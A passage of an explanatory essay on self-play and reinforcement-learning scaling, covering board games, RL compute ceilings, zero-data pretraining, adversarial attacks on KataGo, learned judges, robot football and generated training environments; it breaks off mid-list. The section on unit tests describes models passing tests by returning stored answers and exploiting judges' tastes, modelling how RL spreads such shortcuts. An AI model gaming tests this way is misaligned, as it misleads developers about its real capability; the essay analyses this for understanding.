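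Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Perfect play on the 9 × 9 board took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the same factor held up to 19 × 19, the size of a Go board, perfect play would take nearly 100,000 years on that card, though a program can beat every human long before it plays perfectly. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the sizes Jones tested, but curves fitted to the smaller boards predicted results on the larger ones, and the predictions improved as Jones added more board sizes.

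Jones also measured how far training can replace search during a match. Ten times as much training let a player reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. A player that had to examine 150 positions per move, for example, would then need to examine only 10. The extra training reduces total computation only if the player makes enough moves, because training happens once, while search is repeated for every move.

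Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the exercise with Connect Four and Pentago, a game of five in a row in which players also rotate parts of the board. They describe each player by a strength $\gamma$, such that player $i$ has an expected score of $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$ against player $j$. An Elo rating is $400\log_{10}\gamma$, so a straight line in Elo means that strength is a power of compute:

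$$\gamma \propto C^{\alpha}$$

| Game | Exponent $\alpha$ | Elo points for ten times the compute | Expected score against a player with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | About 1.3 | About 500 | 95% |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 78% |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 78% |

The matching exponents for Connect Four and Pentago are surprising, because the games differ a lot in length and in the number of possible moves. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex has a higher exponent. The cause may be the game itself, or that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider, while Neumann and Gros only made theirs wider. An exponent measured in one game is therefore a poor guide to the exponent in another.

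They also worked out how to divide compute between a larger network and more training. The best network size grew roughly as $C^{0.62}$, where $C$ is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the network about four times larger and use the rest for more games. By this trend, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were much too small for their compute. DeepMind may have trained small networks for too long, although the trend comes from Connect Four and may not extend to Go.

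Later work has mostly built on these results. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) presents a more flexible formula that accurately extrapolated Jones's curve for search during a match. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) restates both sets of results and emphasises that developers can use them to choose the best network size before training starts.

In these games, each further gain of the same size in rating takes ten times as much computation as the last, but the gains continue until play is almost perfect. Reinforcement learning on language models has so far looked less favourable, because the gains can stop well short of a perfect score.

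### A ceiling short of perfection

The largest public study of this is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a fixed collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. There was no proposer, so this was the solver's half of self-play on its own. Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted this curve to the average share of correct answers:

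$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

- $R$ is the score after an amount of training compute $C$.
- $R_0$ is the score at the start.
- $A$ is the ceiling, the score that training approaches but never passes.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- $B$ sets how steeply the score rises around that midpoint.

The curve is a sigmoid, or S-shape, when compute is on a logarithmic scale. Rearranging it makes it easier to interpret:

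$$\frac{R-R_0}{A-R} = \left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^{B}$$

The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come. If $B$ is 1, doubling the compute doubles this ratio. Doubling the ratio is a large improvement in the middle of the curve and a tiny one near the top.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, which gave a ceiling of 64.5%. They then continued the run to 100,000 hours, and the scores stayed close to the prediction. Three shorter runs with identical settings gave ceilings within about 1.5 points of one another, so the method seems fairly reliable. But they tested the prediction over only a doubling of compute, on problems from the same collection as the training set.

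The ceiling depends on the method and the model. In an early version of the training recipe, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. In the final recipe, which had other safeguards, the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling. A much larger model overtook the small model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer who extrapolates one curve will miss such improvements, which have come from better methods rather than longer training.

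Khatri and colleagues define the ceiling for a fixed model and fixed training data. In self-play, a proposer changes the data, so a ceiling measured without a proposer doesn't limit self-play. Self-play may still have its own ceiling, as it did in the Lean experiments by Bailey and colleagues, where the estimated ceiling was only 7% higher with self-play than without it.

### Why early results can't reveal a ceiling

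As an invented example of such a curve, suppose a model starts at 40% and has a ceiling of 67%, with $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ equal to one million rollouts (complete attempts at a problem). It reaches 53.5% after one million rollouts, 64.5% after 10 million and 66.7% after 100 million. The first tenfold increase adds 11 points and the second only about two.

Suppose a researcher has results only from 250,000 to 4 million rollouts and fits them with a straight line that gains 4.14 points with each doubling.

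| Rollouts | Curve with a ceiling of 67% | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 45.4% | 45.2% |
| 500,000 | 49.0% | 49.4% |
| 1 million | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| 2 million | 58.0% | 57.6% |
| 4 million | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| 10 million | 64.5% | 67.3% |
| 100 million | 66.7% | 81.0% |
| 1 billion | 67.0% | 94.8% |

The two differ by at most 0.4 points over the range the researcher can see, which is about as much as chance alone can shift a score with 1,000 test problems and 16 attempts at each. But at 100 million rollouts they are 14 points apart.

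Results from well before the midpoint are even less informative. When $C$ is much smaller than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the formula is approximately

$$R \approx R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{C_{\text{mid}}^{B}}\,C^{B}$$

This is a power law with no ceiling. The early results determine only the fraction, so they can't distinguish a high ceiling with a late midpoint from a low ceiling with an early one. In the example, the score after 50,000 rollouts stays at 41.3% when the ceiling is raised from 67% to 94% and the midpoint is moved to two million rollouts.

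The choice of formula matters just as much with real data. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the first 50,000 hours of their long run, and it predicted an eventual score of 100%. When they left out the first 5,000 hours, the prediction fell to 74%. The model levelled off near 65%, which the power law predicted correctly only when they fitted it to the later part of the run.

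Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with a straight line on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fitted both to the first 200 training steps, where the two fits were often nearly identical, and then continued training to step 350, almost twice the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off, as the sigmoid predicted. Predictions were fairly reliable for mathematics and much less so for programming and planning. Cheng and colleagues also report that Meta found straight-line gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026. Such gains don't rule out a ceiling, since the middle of a sigmoid looks like a straight line.

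A rising curve also doesn't show whether the model can solve a wider range of problems. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, as in Yue and colleagues', training on mathematics often raised the first-attempt score but lowered the share of problems solved within many attempts (1,024 in Cheng and colleagues' case). Both measures rose on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts went from 34% to 51%.

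### Self-play from random weights

Most language models start self-play after learning from human text. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed that head start, as AlphaGo Zero had done for Go. Their system consists of two small transformers, a generator and a learner, both of which start from random weights. A round of training works like this:

1. The generator writes programs in a minimal language with eight basic instructions, such as moving along a row of memory cells, adding one, repeating a loop and outputting a number. Ten more symbols stand for common combinations. Any string of symbols is a valid program, so even a random generator produces something that runs.
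2. A computer runs the programs and records their output as a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). One short program outputs 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.
3. The learner trains to predict each byte of the output from the bytes before it, just as a language model learns to predict text.
4. The generator earns a reward for programs whose output helps the learner improve.

The system also reuses old programs and makes small random changes to good ones.

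The reward was the hardest part to design. Rewarding output that is difficult to predict would encourage the generator to produce random bytes, which are as difficult as possible and teach nothing. It is an extreme version of the problem in Lean, where the proposer learned to write cluttered theorems. Cowsik and colleagues instead use

$$r = \left|\left\langle \nabla_\theta L(y;\theta),\; P \odot (\theta_{\text{past}}-\theta)\right\rangle\right|$$

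$\theta$ stands for the learner's current weights, $\theta_{\text{past}}$ for its weights halfway through the training so far, and $L(y;\theta)$ for its prediction error on the output $y$. $P$ adjusts the scale of each weight. The formula measures how closely the weight change that would help predict this output lines up with the change that training has made since the halfway point. The reward is low for output the learner already predicts well, which calls for almost no change, and for random bytes, which call for changes in no consistent direction. It is high when the learner can still learn something from the output that builds on what it has recently been learning.

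After training, Cowsik and colleagues tested the learner on real data it had never trained on, including web text, images, speech and DNA. They measured its loss in bits per byte, where guessing uniformly costs 8 bits and lower is better. For each kind of data, they took the best results at each level of compute and fitted

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is the loss that no amount of this training would remove and $\alpha$ sets how fast the rest shrinks. To find out whether the generator mattered, they also trained a learner on programs drawn at random from the same language, with shorter programs more likely. They published no exponent for this baseline, but its loss improved much more slowly with compute. The last two columns of the table compare learners with one million parameters.

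| Data | Exponent with self-play | Published exponents for training on such data | Loss with self-play | Loss with random programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| Small colour images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| Speech | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 | 2.27 | 3.93 |
| Melodies | 0.249 | None found | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Formal proofs | 0.129 | 0.17 | 3.38 | 7.39 |
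| C programs | 0.116 | 0.17 | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Human DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 | 2.29 | 3.02 |

With an exponent of 0.123, ten times as much compute removes about a quarter of the removable loss on text, and halving that loss takes about 280 times as much compute. The exponents are similar to those for ordinary training, and several are higher. This does not mean that self-play is the better way to learn to predict text, because each curve approaches its own floor $E$, which is higher for a model that has never seen the data. Fitting the floor also creates the same ambiguity as fitting a ceiling, since a higher estimate of $E$ makes the remaining loss seem to shrink faster. Two encodings of the same images gave exponents of 0.145 and 0.066, so the individual figures are probably not very precise.

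The comparison with random programs is stronger evidence. The random-program learner did little better than guessing on text, images and code, although its programs came from the same language. The generator evidently found useful programs that random sampling almost never produces. Within 512 rounds, self-play runs had produced programs that output Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. Cowsik and colleagues found no programs for any of these sequences among 164 million random ones. The self-play learner also picked up some simple tasks from examples in its input, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, but the random-program learner mostly failed at these.

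The absolute results are still poor. A model that used only the frequency of each character in ordinary English prose would need about 4.5 bits per byte, less than the one-million-parameter learner's 5.34. The learner, however, has to estimate even those frequencies from the passage it is given. A hand-designed source of artificial grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

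The largest models had fewer than 25 million parameters, compared with four billion in even the smaller R-Zero experiments, so nobody knows if the trend continues at useful sizes. "Zero data" means that the models never trained on natural data, but Cowsik and colleagues did use the loss on web text and DNA to choose the learning rate, batch size and other settings. They also chose the reward after trying several alternatives.

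The most basic limit is that the programs, like the rules of chess, contain no facts about the world. A learner can discover from them only that sequences tend to repeat, nest or follow a rule, though text and music have such patterns too. Cowsik and colleagues accept this and suggest using self-play to prepare a model for ordinary training. In their test, a model that began with self-play needed 320 million tokens of audio data to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. By the end, the difference in loss was small. The comparison also leaves out the computation used for self-play. They argue that this is fair because one self-trained model can be the starting point for many others.

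### What a pass or a fail can teach

Cowsik and colleagues' learner gets feedback on every byte it predicts. A solver with a pass-or-fail checker gets feedback once per rollout, and usually less than one bit of it. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when $p$ is 0.01, because a failure that was 99% certain reveals very little. It takes about 12 rollouts at a 1% success rate to supply as much information as one at 50%. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that already succeeds 99% of the time also learns slowly from further practice. That is a problem for developers who want very high reliability.

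A proposer that sets problems of the right difficulty can keep $p$ near one half and so recover most of that factor of 12, but it can't raise the one-bit limit or shorten the rollouts.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that this limit becomes a serious problem as tasks get longer. He compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, in which a model learns from every token of human text. Each token supplies up to 16 bits of information at the start of pretraining and perhaps 3 bits near the end, when the model can already predict most of what comes next. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a signal of whether its answer was right, so it gets at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that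 a rollout is about a million tokens long, which would give the model at most a millionth of a bit per token. The figure would be far lower for a project lasting a month.

Reinforcement learning has made Go programs superhuman, but Ord thinks the lack of information will limit how broadly it improves models. He expects them to improve greatly at the tasks developers train them on and less at everything else. Cheng and colleagues' results only partly fit this. The same mathematics training had opposite effects on a Qwen model and a Gemma model in many tasks outside mathematics and programming, so how far a skill spreads also depends on the base model.

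Counting bits is a limited argument, as Ord acknowledges. The count is a maximum, and a model may use little of what it receives. One bit about whether a program works can be more useful than thousands of bits about the wording of a web comment. Developers can also get more information from each rollout by giving partial credit, as Explorer-Zero does with its saved states, although Ord doubts that a graded score provides more than a few useful bits.

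A low rate of information also doesn't by itself explain why returns should get worse as training grows. Suppose a score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in the information received. If every rollout takes the same compute and carries the same fraction of a bit, ten times the compute still yields ten times the information, and the score rises by 10 points. The low rate increases the compute needed to reach a given score, but it doesn't change the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. That gain shrinks only if each bit takes more compute to obtain as training goes on, for example because rollouts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of rollouts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundred times the compute then yields only ten times as many rollouts, and the score rises by 10 points instead of 20.

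### The price of the next improvement

Ord's second argument, in the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, relies on measured results that OpenAI had published in charts for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On AIME problems, letting o1 use 100 times as much compute to think raised its score from about 20% to 80%. The slope for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so the same gain from training would take about 10,000 times as much compute. A chart for o3 showed a roughly similar trend, with the score rising from 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

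These increases were feasible because developers initially used very little compute for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, according to Khatri and colleagues, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that level, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by about a third. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by almost ten. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model was using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining by July 2025.

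Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times as much reinforcement learning. His estimate assumes that 100 times as much training compute is worth 1,000 times as much compute at the time of use, a rate he attributes to Jones and to Epoch AI. Jones's own figure is 15 times as much compute at the time of use for every 10 times as much in training, which makes 100 times as much training worth only 225 times and lowers Ord's estimate to about 50,000. This is still far out of reach for a company already using hundreds of thousands of chips, so the correction doesn't change his conclusion. The more important weakness is that his estimate holds the method and the base model fixed, while Khatri and colleagues found that changing either can raise the whole curve of performance against compute. Companies publish too little about their training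 for outsiders to check whether the slope Ord uses has held for newer models.

Ord's figures also differ from those for Hex, where ten times as much training replaced about 15 times as much search. In OpenAI's models, it replaced only about three times as much thinking. One likely reason is that AlphaZero's network learns from the search at every move, so a game of 200 moves supplies 200 detailed corrections as well as the final result. Producing these corrections takes a lot of computation, but their number grows with the length of the game. AlphaProof has a similar advantage because it can search over the individual steps of a proof. A language model that writes a million tokens and then receives a single pass or fail gets no such corrections along the way.

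## Whether the method works without exact checking

A single pass-or-fail result teaches a model little, and a wrong one can do harm. The rules of Go, the Lean proof checker and the arithmetic in TensorGame always give the right result. Unit tests, AI judges and physics simulators are sometimes wrong, but most useful work has no better checker. If self-generated experience also works with these imperfect checkers, it could be used well beyond games and proofs. Even with exact checking, though, a model can still play badly, as the best Go programs sometimes do.

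### Exact rules and the positions nobody plays

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly through self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained to beat it. They won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), but human amateurs beat them easily.

KataGo beats people, people beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo, a rock-paper-scissors pattern that AlphaGo Zero's designers had not seen in Go. The Elo scale would put the attacking program far above any person, because a 97% score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 points.

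The best-known attack leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the stones until it is too late to save them. More search doesn't reliably prevent this. The attack could still beat KataGo when the program was making ten million search visits per move, compared with the 1,600 simulations that AlphaGo Zero used. The weakness is not peculiar to KataGo, since one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to play the attack without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

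The likely explanation is that self-play trains a network only on positions that its own games reach. If $d(s)$ is how often position $s$ comes up in those games, $v(s)$ is the network's estimate of the result and $z$ is the actual result, training reduces

$$\sum_s d(s)\,\mathbb{E}\left[(z - v(s))^2\right]$$

The network can badly misjudge a position that never comes up without affecting the total, because $d(s)$ is zero there. If a player never attacks large rings, playing against a copy of itself won't teach it that it can't defend them. Search helps only partly, because it uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Applying the rules would reveal the mistake if a game got that far. An exact checker ensures that every result the network learns from is correct, but those results may still leave out some kinds of positions.

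KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training, and in February 2024 they added positions from two more attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an older attacking program, after further training, won 56% of its games against the updated KataGo, even at 65,536 visits per move. Its rings were larger and more oblong than those in the original attack. The original attack had won more often against KataGo before this defensive training, so the defence helped, but it did not teach KataGo to handle rings in general.

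Self-play seems to leave larger weaknesses in some games than in others. *GARIP* (2026) trained players by ordinary self-play, froze them, and then trained a new opponent to beat each one. In Connect Four, the new opponent won 79% of its games, and longer self-play didn't lower that rate. In another game, the opponent's win rate fell from 52% to 28% as self-play continued. These were short runs of 1,000 updates, so the percentages are weak evidence about a program like KataGo. The paper also tried keeping a player close to a running average of its earlier versions, which helped in games where plain self-play cycled between strategies.

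Gaps of this kind did not harm AlphaTensor, which needed only one good game and had no opponent looking for boards it played badly. Likewise, a proof that AlphaProof finds is valid however badly the system does on other problems. An agent that negotiates contracts or defends a computer network is more like KataGo, because it has to cope with every situation it meets, including those that someone has set up to defeat it.

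### Tests that a solver can pass without doing the task

Unit tests run a program on a few chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Each test is exact for its own input but shows little about how the program handles others. If the task is to write a function that sorts lists, and the tests use three lists, a program can pass by recognising those three and returning stored answers. AlphaDev's three-number routine was a rare case in which 13 tests could cover every possible order.

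Reinforcement learning spreads such shortcuts, because it rewards whatever passes. Suppose a solver takes a shortcut in 2% of its attempts and the shortcut always passes, while only 10% of its honest attempts do. Out of 1,000 attempts, 98 honest ones and 20 shortcuts pass, so shortcuts make up 17% of the successes. If the developers now train the model to imitate its successes, about 17% of its next attempts will be shortcuts. Each round changes the odds of a shortcut by the same factor:

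$$\frac{x_{t+1}}{1-x_{t+1}} = \frac{x_t}{1-x_t}\cdot\frac{q}{p}$$

Here $x_t$ is the share of attempts that use the shortcut in round $t$, $q$ is the shortcut's pass rate and $p$ is the pass rate of honest attempts. With $q = 1$ and $p = 0.1$, the share rises from 2% to 17%, then 67%, then 95% over three rounds. If only 1% of honest attempts passed, the share would reach 67% after one round. Actual training moves in smaller steps, and honest attempts improve along the way. But shortcuts have the greatest advantage on hard problems, where developers also most want new abilities.

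Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. Even if honest attempts keep passing only 10% of the time, the overall pass rate in this example climbs from about 12% to 96% in three rounds. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would wrongly conclude that the model had become much more capable.

Developers can keep some tests hidden or write more of them, which makes shortcuts harder for the model to find. They can also have a person or another model read the code. A reader can notice stored answers that the tests miss, but may overlook a shortcut or reject an unusual solution that works.

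### Tasks that only a judge can score

For advice, essays and explanations, there is no set of tests to run. The usual substitute is a judge, a model that scores the answers. This can work if the judge recognises good answers more reliably than the solver writes them, which is the generation–verification gap again. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, raise two objections to judges. The solver can't improve beyond what the judge can recognise, and it may learn to exploit the judge's tastes, such as a preference for long or neatly formatted answers. G-Zero therefore trains without a judge:

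1. The proposer writes a request and a short hint on how to answer it well.
2. The solver answers without seeing the hint. The system then calculates how much less likely the solver would have been to write that answer if it had seen the hint.
3. The solver answers again, this time with the hint. Training makes it favour the second answer over the first, so that it learns to write such answers without help.

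The quantity in the second step, called Hint-δ, is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\pi$ gives the solver's probabilities, $q$ is the request, $h$ is the hint and $a_1,\dots,a_T$ are the tokens of the first answer. A value of 0.05, typical of the pairs used in training, means that the hint makes each token about 5% less likely on average. The proposer's reward is $\delta$, minus penalties for hints of more than 200 characters and for requests that resemble others in the batch. The solver trains only on pairs in the lower half of the range, partly because a very large shift may mean that the hint gave the answer away.

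Hint-δ measures how much a hint changes an answer, not whether the answer improves. A misleading hint can change an answer as much as a helpful one, and the loop has no step that distinguishes them. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method approaches the best possible solver, but the guarantee is useful only if few of the pairs favour the worse answer.

After two rounds, the average of seven scores rose slightly, from 34.0% to 35.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 42.8% to 43.9% for a Llama model of the same size. Four of the seven scores come from one instruction-following test, marked in four ways. AlpacaEval, used to test open-ended requests, measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one by GPT-4 Turbo. The Llama model improved from 24.1% to 27.9% on it, but the Qwen model fell from 8.9% to 8.5%. Although the method itself uses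 no judge, this evaluation relied on one, another, much larger Qwen model. The Qwen model's largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, from 7.2% to 12.4%, although less than a tenth of the training pairs were about mathematics.

J-Zero, the system that kept improving for ten rounds, scores answers with a judge that it also trains. The solver's reward is the judge's score. The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's average score, less a penalty for repetition, which favors requests that the solver handles badly. The judge learns from pairs of answers. Some pair an assembled answer with one from a single attempt. Others pair the solver's answer with the proposer's own attempt at the same request, and the solver's should be better because only the solver has been trained to answer.

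Chu and colleagues tested both assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, to pick the better answer in each pair. In the first round, Claude agreed with the assumed ranking in 88% of the solver-over-proposer pairs but only 21% of the assembled-answer pairs. Training used equal numbers of each, so Claude agreed with only about 55% of the rankings first used to train the judge. Later, agreement fell to about 66% for the solver-over-proposer pairs and rose to between 70% and 80% for the assembled-answer pairs. The system improved despite the low initial agreement, which suggests that a learning loop can tolerate considerable error in its judge's training.

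The table shows average scores on three tests of open-ended tasks, including AlpacaEval and creative writing. Chu and colleagues ran all the systems themselves and used two other models, Qwen3.6-27B and gemma-4-31B, as judges.

| Base model | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | G-Zero | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | J-Zero with a fixed judge | 9.6 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | J-Zero | 9.6 | 20.8 |
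| Qwen3-8B-Base | G-Zero | 13.2 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | J-Zero | 13.2 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | J-Zero | 17.0 | 17.3 |

With a fixed judge, the 4-billion-parameter model kept pace with the trained-judge version for three rounds and then levelled off. Training the judge accounts for about 40% of the model's total gain.

J-Zero probably taught the Qwen models more than how to please judges, because they also improved on mathematics problems with known answers, the larger one from 45.4% to 55.3%. But J-Zero improved the Llama model very little, and that model had already been trained to follow instructions. The Qwen models were base models and may have learned mainly to answer in an orderly way. Chu and colleagues also used the test scores to decide when to stop training, which tends to inflate the final scores.

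The two papers report different AlpacaEval scores even for the model they both started from, Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 8.9% in the G-Zero paper and 12.9% in the J-Zero paper. After G-Zero training, the score fell to 8.5% in the G-Zero paper but rose to 18.4% in the J-Zero paper. Both papers used models rather than people as judges. The judges were different, and Chu and colleagues repeated the training with some settings of their own, so the cause of the difference is unclear. More games against a fixed opponent would settle such a dispute in chess, but for open-ended answers researchers first have to agree on who should judge.

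### Football in a simulator

A simulated football match has an exact score because the program can compute whether the ball crossed the line. But its physics is only approximate, so Sutton's objection to simulators applies. For example, a robot might learn to rely on a simulated floor that grips its feet better than a real one would. The only sure way to find such errors is to test the result on a real robot.

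In September 2026, the robotics company Skild AI reported in *Physical Self-Play* that its model S1 had learned football by playing against recent versions of itself, with scoring as the only objective. S1 learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball and tackle without separate rewards for these skills. After 140 simulated years of training, the company transferred the policy to a humanoid robot and "challenged it to a match".

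That much practice is feasible only in simulation. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the model sets the angle of every joint 50 times a second, which over 140 years comes to about 220 billion decisions. A simulator running 5,000 matches at once at normal speed would take about ten days to complete that much play. Skild has not published how long training took or how much computation it used.

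Before self-play, S1 had already learned from human videos, from people wearing sensor gloves or steering robots remotely, and from simulation. Humanoids Daily points out that it had also practised kicking and dribbling in drills that each had a human reference and a separate reward. Self-play then taught it to combine and adapt these skills. This training resembles that of AlphaStar, which began with human games, more than that of AlphaGo Zero.

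The only evidence so far is Skild AI's own account and videos. The company gives no match results, success rates or comparison with a robot trained only on the drills, and nobody can properly replicate the work until the company publishes its methods. It argues that models pre-trained on human data are limited to human ability and that self-play will take robots far beyond it, but its report contains no measurement that could test this claim. The basic idea is more credible because Google DeepMind had already transferred football skills from simulation to miniature humanoids, in research published in 2024.

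According to Таралеж's *Робот срещу човека?*, a Bulgarian news report on a paper in *Science Robotics*, a Chinese team trained another football robot, a Booster T1 humanoid, in simulation and transferred the result without further training. The report doesn't describe the robot as using self-play. The robot succeeded with 80–90% of its shots towards the area in front of it. The researchers used recordings of athletes to make its movements more natural, and they simulated camera noise, recognition errors and blind spots to prepare it for real conditions. They could allow for these faults because they knew about them in advance. Kicking a ball is also much simpler than playing a match, in which an opponent can keep producing situations that the simulator's designers didn't foresee.

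### Who builds the environments

Go came with its rules, but someone has to build the environments for most other work, and vendors now sell them. ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, reports that a vendor might build a copy of PowerPoint where a model can practise making slides, along with a list of criteria for scoring each deck. The vendor may hire management consultants and professional designers to write the criteria. For programming, ChinaTalk reports, vendors buy companies' code along with the record of its bugs and repairs. The model gets the version with the bug, and the environment tests whether it can find the fix.

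The amounts are large but uncertain. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies are selling Chinese AI developers about half a billion dollars' worth of training data, only part of which is environments. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that major developers have considered spending more than a billion dollars a year on environments. American developers may pay four or five times as much for exclusive use of a product.

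Buyers can't easily tell whether an environment is any good. Its copy of PowerPoint, for example, may have bugs, or its rubric may reward the wrong thing, so someone still has to check the rubric itself. A developer may find the problem only after using a lot of computation on the environment. Chinese developers reportedly buy the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI because those companies have already tried them.

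SPADE is an attempt to have a model do this building work. One language model is both proposer and solver, but the proposer writes a complete environment as a Python program, including its starting state, the effect of each action and the rule for awarding points. It also writes a hint. The solver plays the environment 16 times with the hint and at least 16 times without it, and the proposer's reward depends partly on the difference:

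$$r = \bar r_{\text{with hint}} - \bar r_{\text{without hint}}$$

In one environment about audio, the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a difference of 0.35. The difference is close to zero if the solver has already mastered the environment or can't succeed even with the hint. Rewarding this difference therefore has an advantage over simply rewarding difficulty, which doesn't distinguish hard environments from broken ones. The difference makes up 40% of the reward, and the other 60% is for environments that the solver wins about half the time.

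G-Zero also uses hints, but it measures only whether a hint changes the answer. In SPADE, the environment scores the result, so the hint has to raise the score. But the proposer writes the program that does the scoring, and that program can be wrong. If the proposer writes a physics game with a formula that is off by a factor of two, and the hint explains that formula, the solver fails without the hint and succeeds with it. The proposer then earns a high reward, and the solver learns incorrect physics. A game decided by a coin toss could also earn the full 60% for difficulty. SPADE discards programs that don't run, and its tool-use version has further checks, but a program can run correctly and still misrepresent the world.

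Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on environments from several sources and tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles.

| Source of the environments | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 50.2% |
| RLVE, a set of 400 environments built by people | 53.0% |
| A fixed set written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0% |
| SPADE without outside documents | 53.5% |
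| SPADE without a memory of earlier environments | 53.2% |
| SPADE without a memory or a trained proposer | 40.5% |
| Complete SPADE | 58.3% |

The complete system did better than both fixed sets, even though OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model than the one in SPADE. A proposer that learns can keep adjusting its environments to the solver. The average score rose by 13 points on the four of the eight tests that consist of computer-generated puzzles, which resemble the practice games more than the other tests do, and by about three points on the other four. For the variants in the lower part of the table, the best checkpoints were chosen by test score, so small differences between these variants are unreliable.

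SPADE also depends on human writing. In the games version, each new environment starts from one of 15,000 mathematics and science documents. Without the documents, the proposer at one point wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. By one measure of variety, 100 environments contained the equivalent of 68 different ones with the documents and four without them. These results further support Silver and Sutton's warning about systems with no contact with the outside world, though SPADE's contact is with existing text rather than new observations.

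These results support a weaker version of the view that checking limits what self-play can achieve. KataGo had exact checking and still lost to programs that amateurs can beat, so exact checking is not enough to produce a reliable player. It isn't strictly necessary for learning either, because J-Zero's models improved on problems with known answers after training with a fallible judge. Better checking does make the gains larger and much easier to confirm. No experiment so far shows a model far exceeding human ability on work that only a judge can score.

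For many tasks, people can also improve the checking. A good slide deck has no exact definition, but a rubric can assign points for part of what experts mean by "good". Wei's idea of front-loading covers this, as long as the rubric stays useful after people write it. J-Zero's fixed judge stopped helping after three rounds, and a rubric can stop helping in the same way, because once every deck meets all its criteria, it can no longer separate a good deck from a better one. ChinaTalk reports that environments lose value as models improve, so vendors try to sell each one to as many customers as possible before that happens. SPADE suggests that models could do some of the repeated work of replacing them where a program can keep score. For slides, someone would still have to decide what the next rubric should reward.

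## What self-generated experience implies for forecasts

The inference from AlphaTensor to future AI systems has four steps:

1. A system that generates its own training data doesn't depend on how much people have written.
2. Its progress depends instead on computation, which companies can buy.
3. Since it isn't copying anyone, it passes the human level without slowing down there.
4. All this happens first in fields where a program can check the results.

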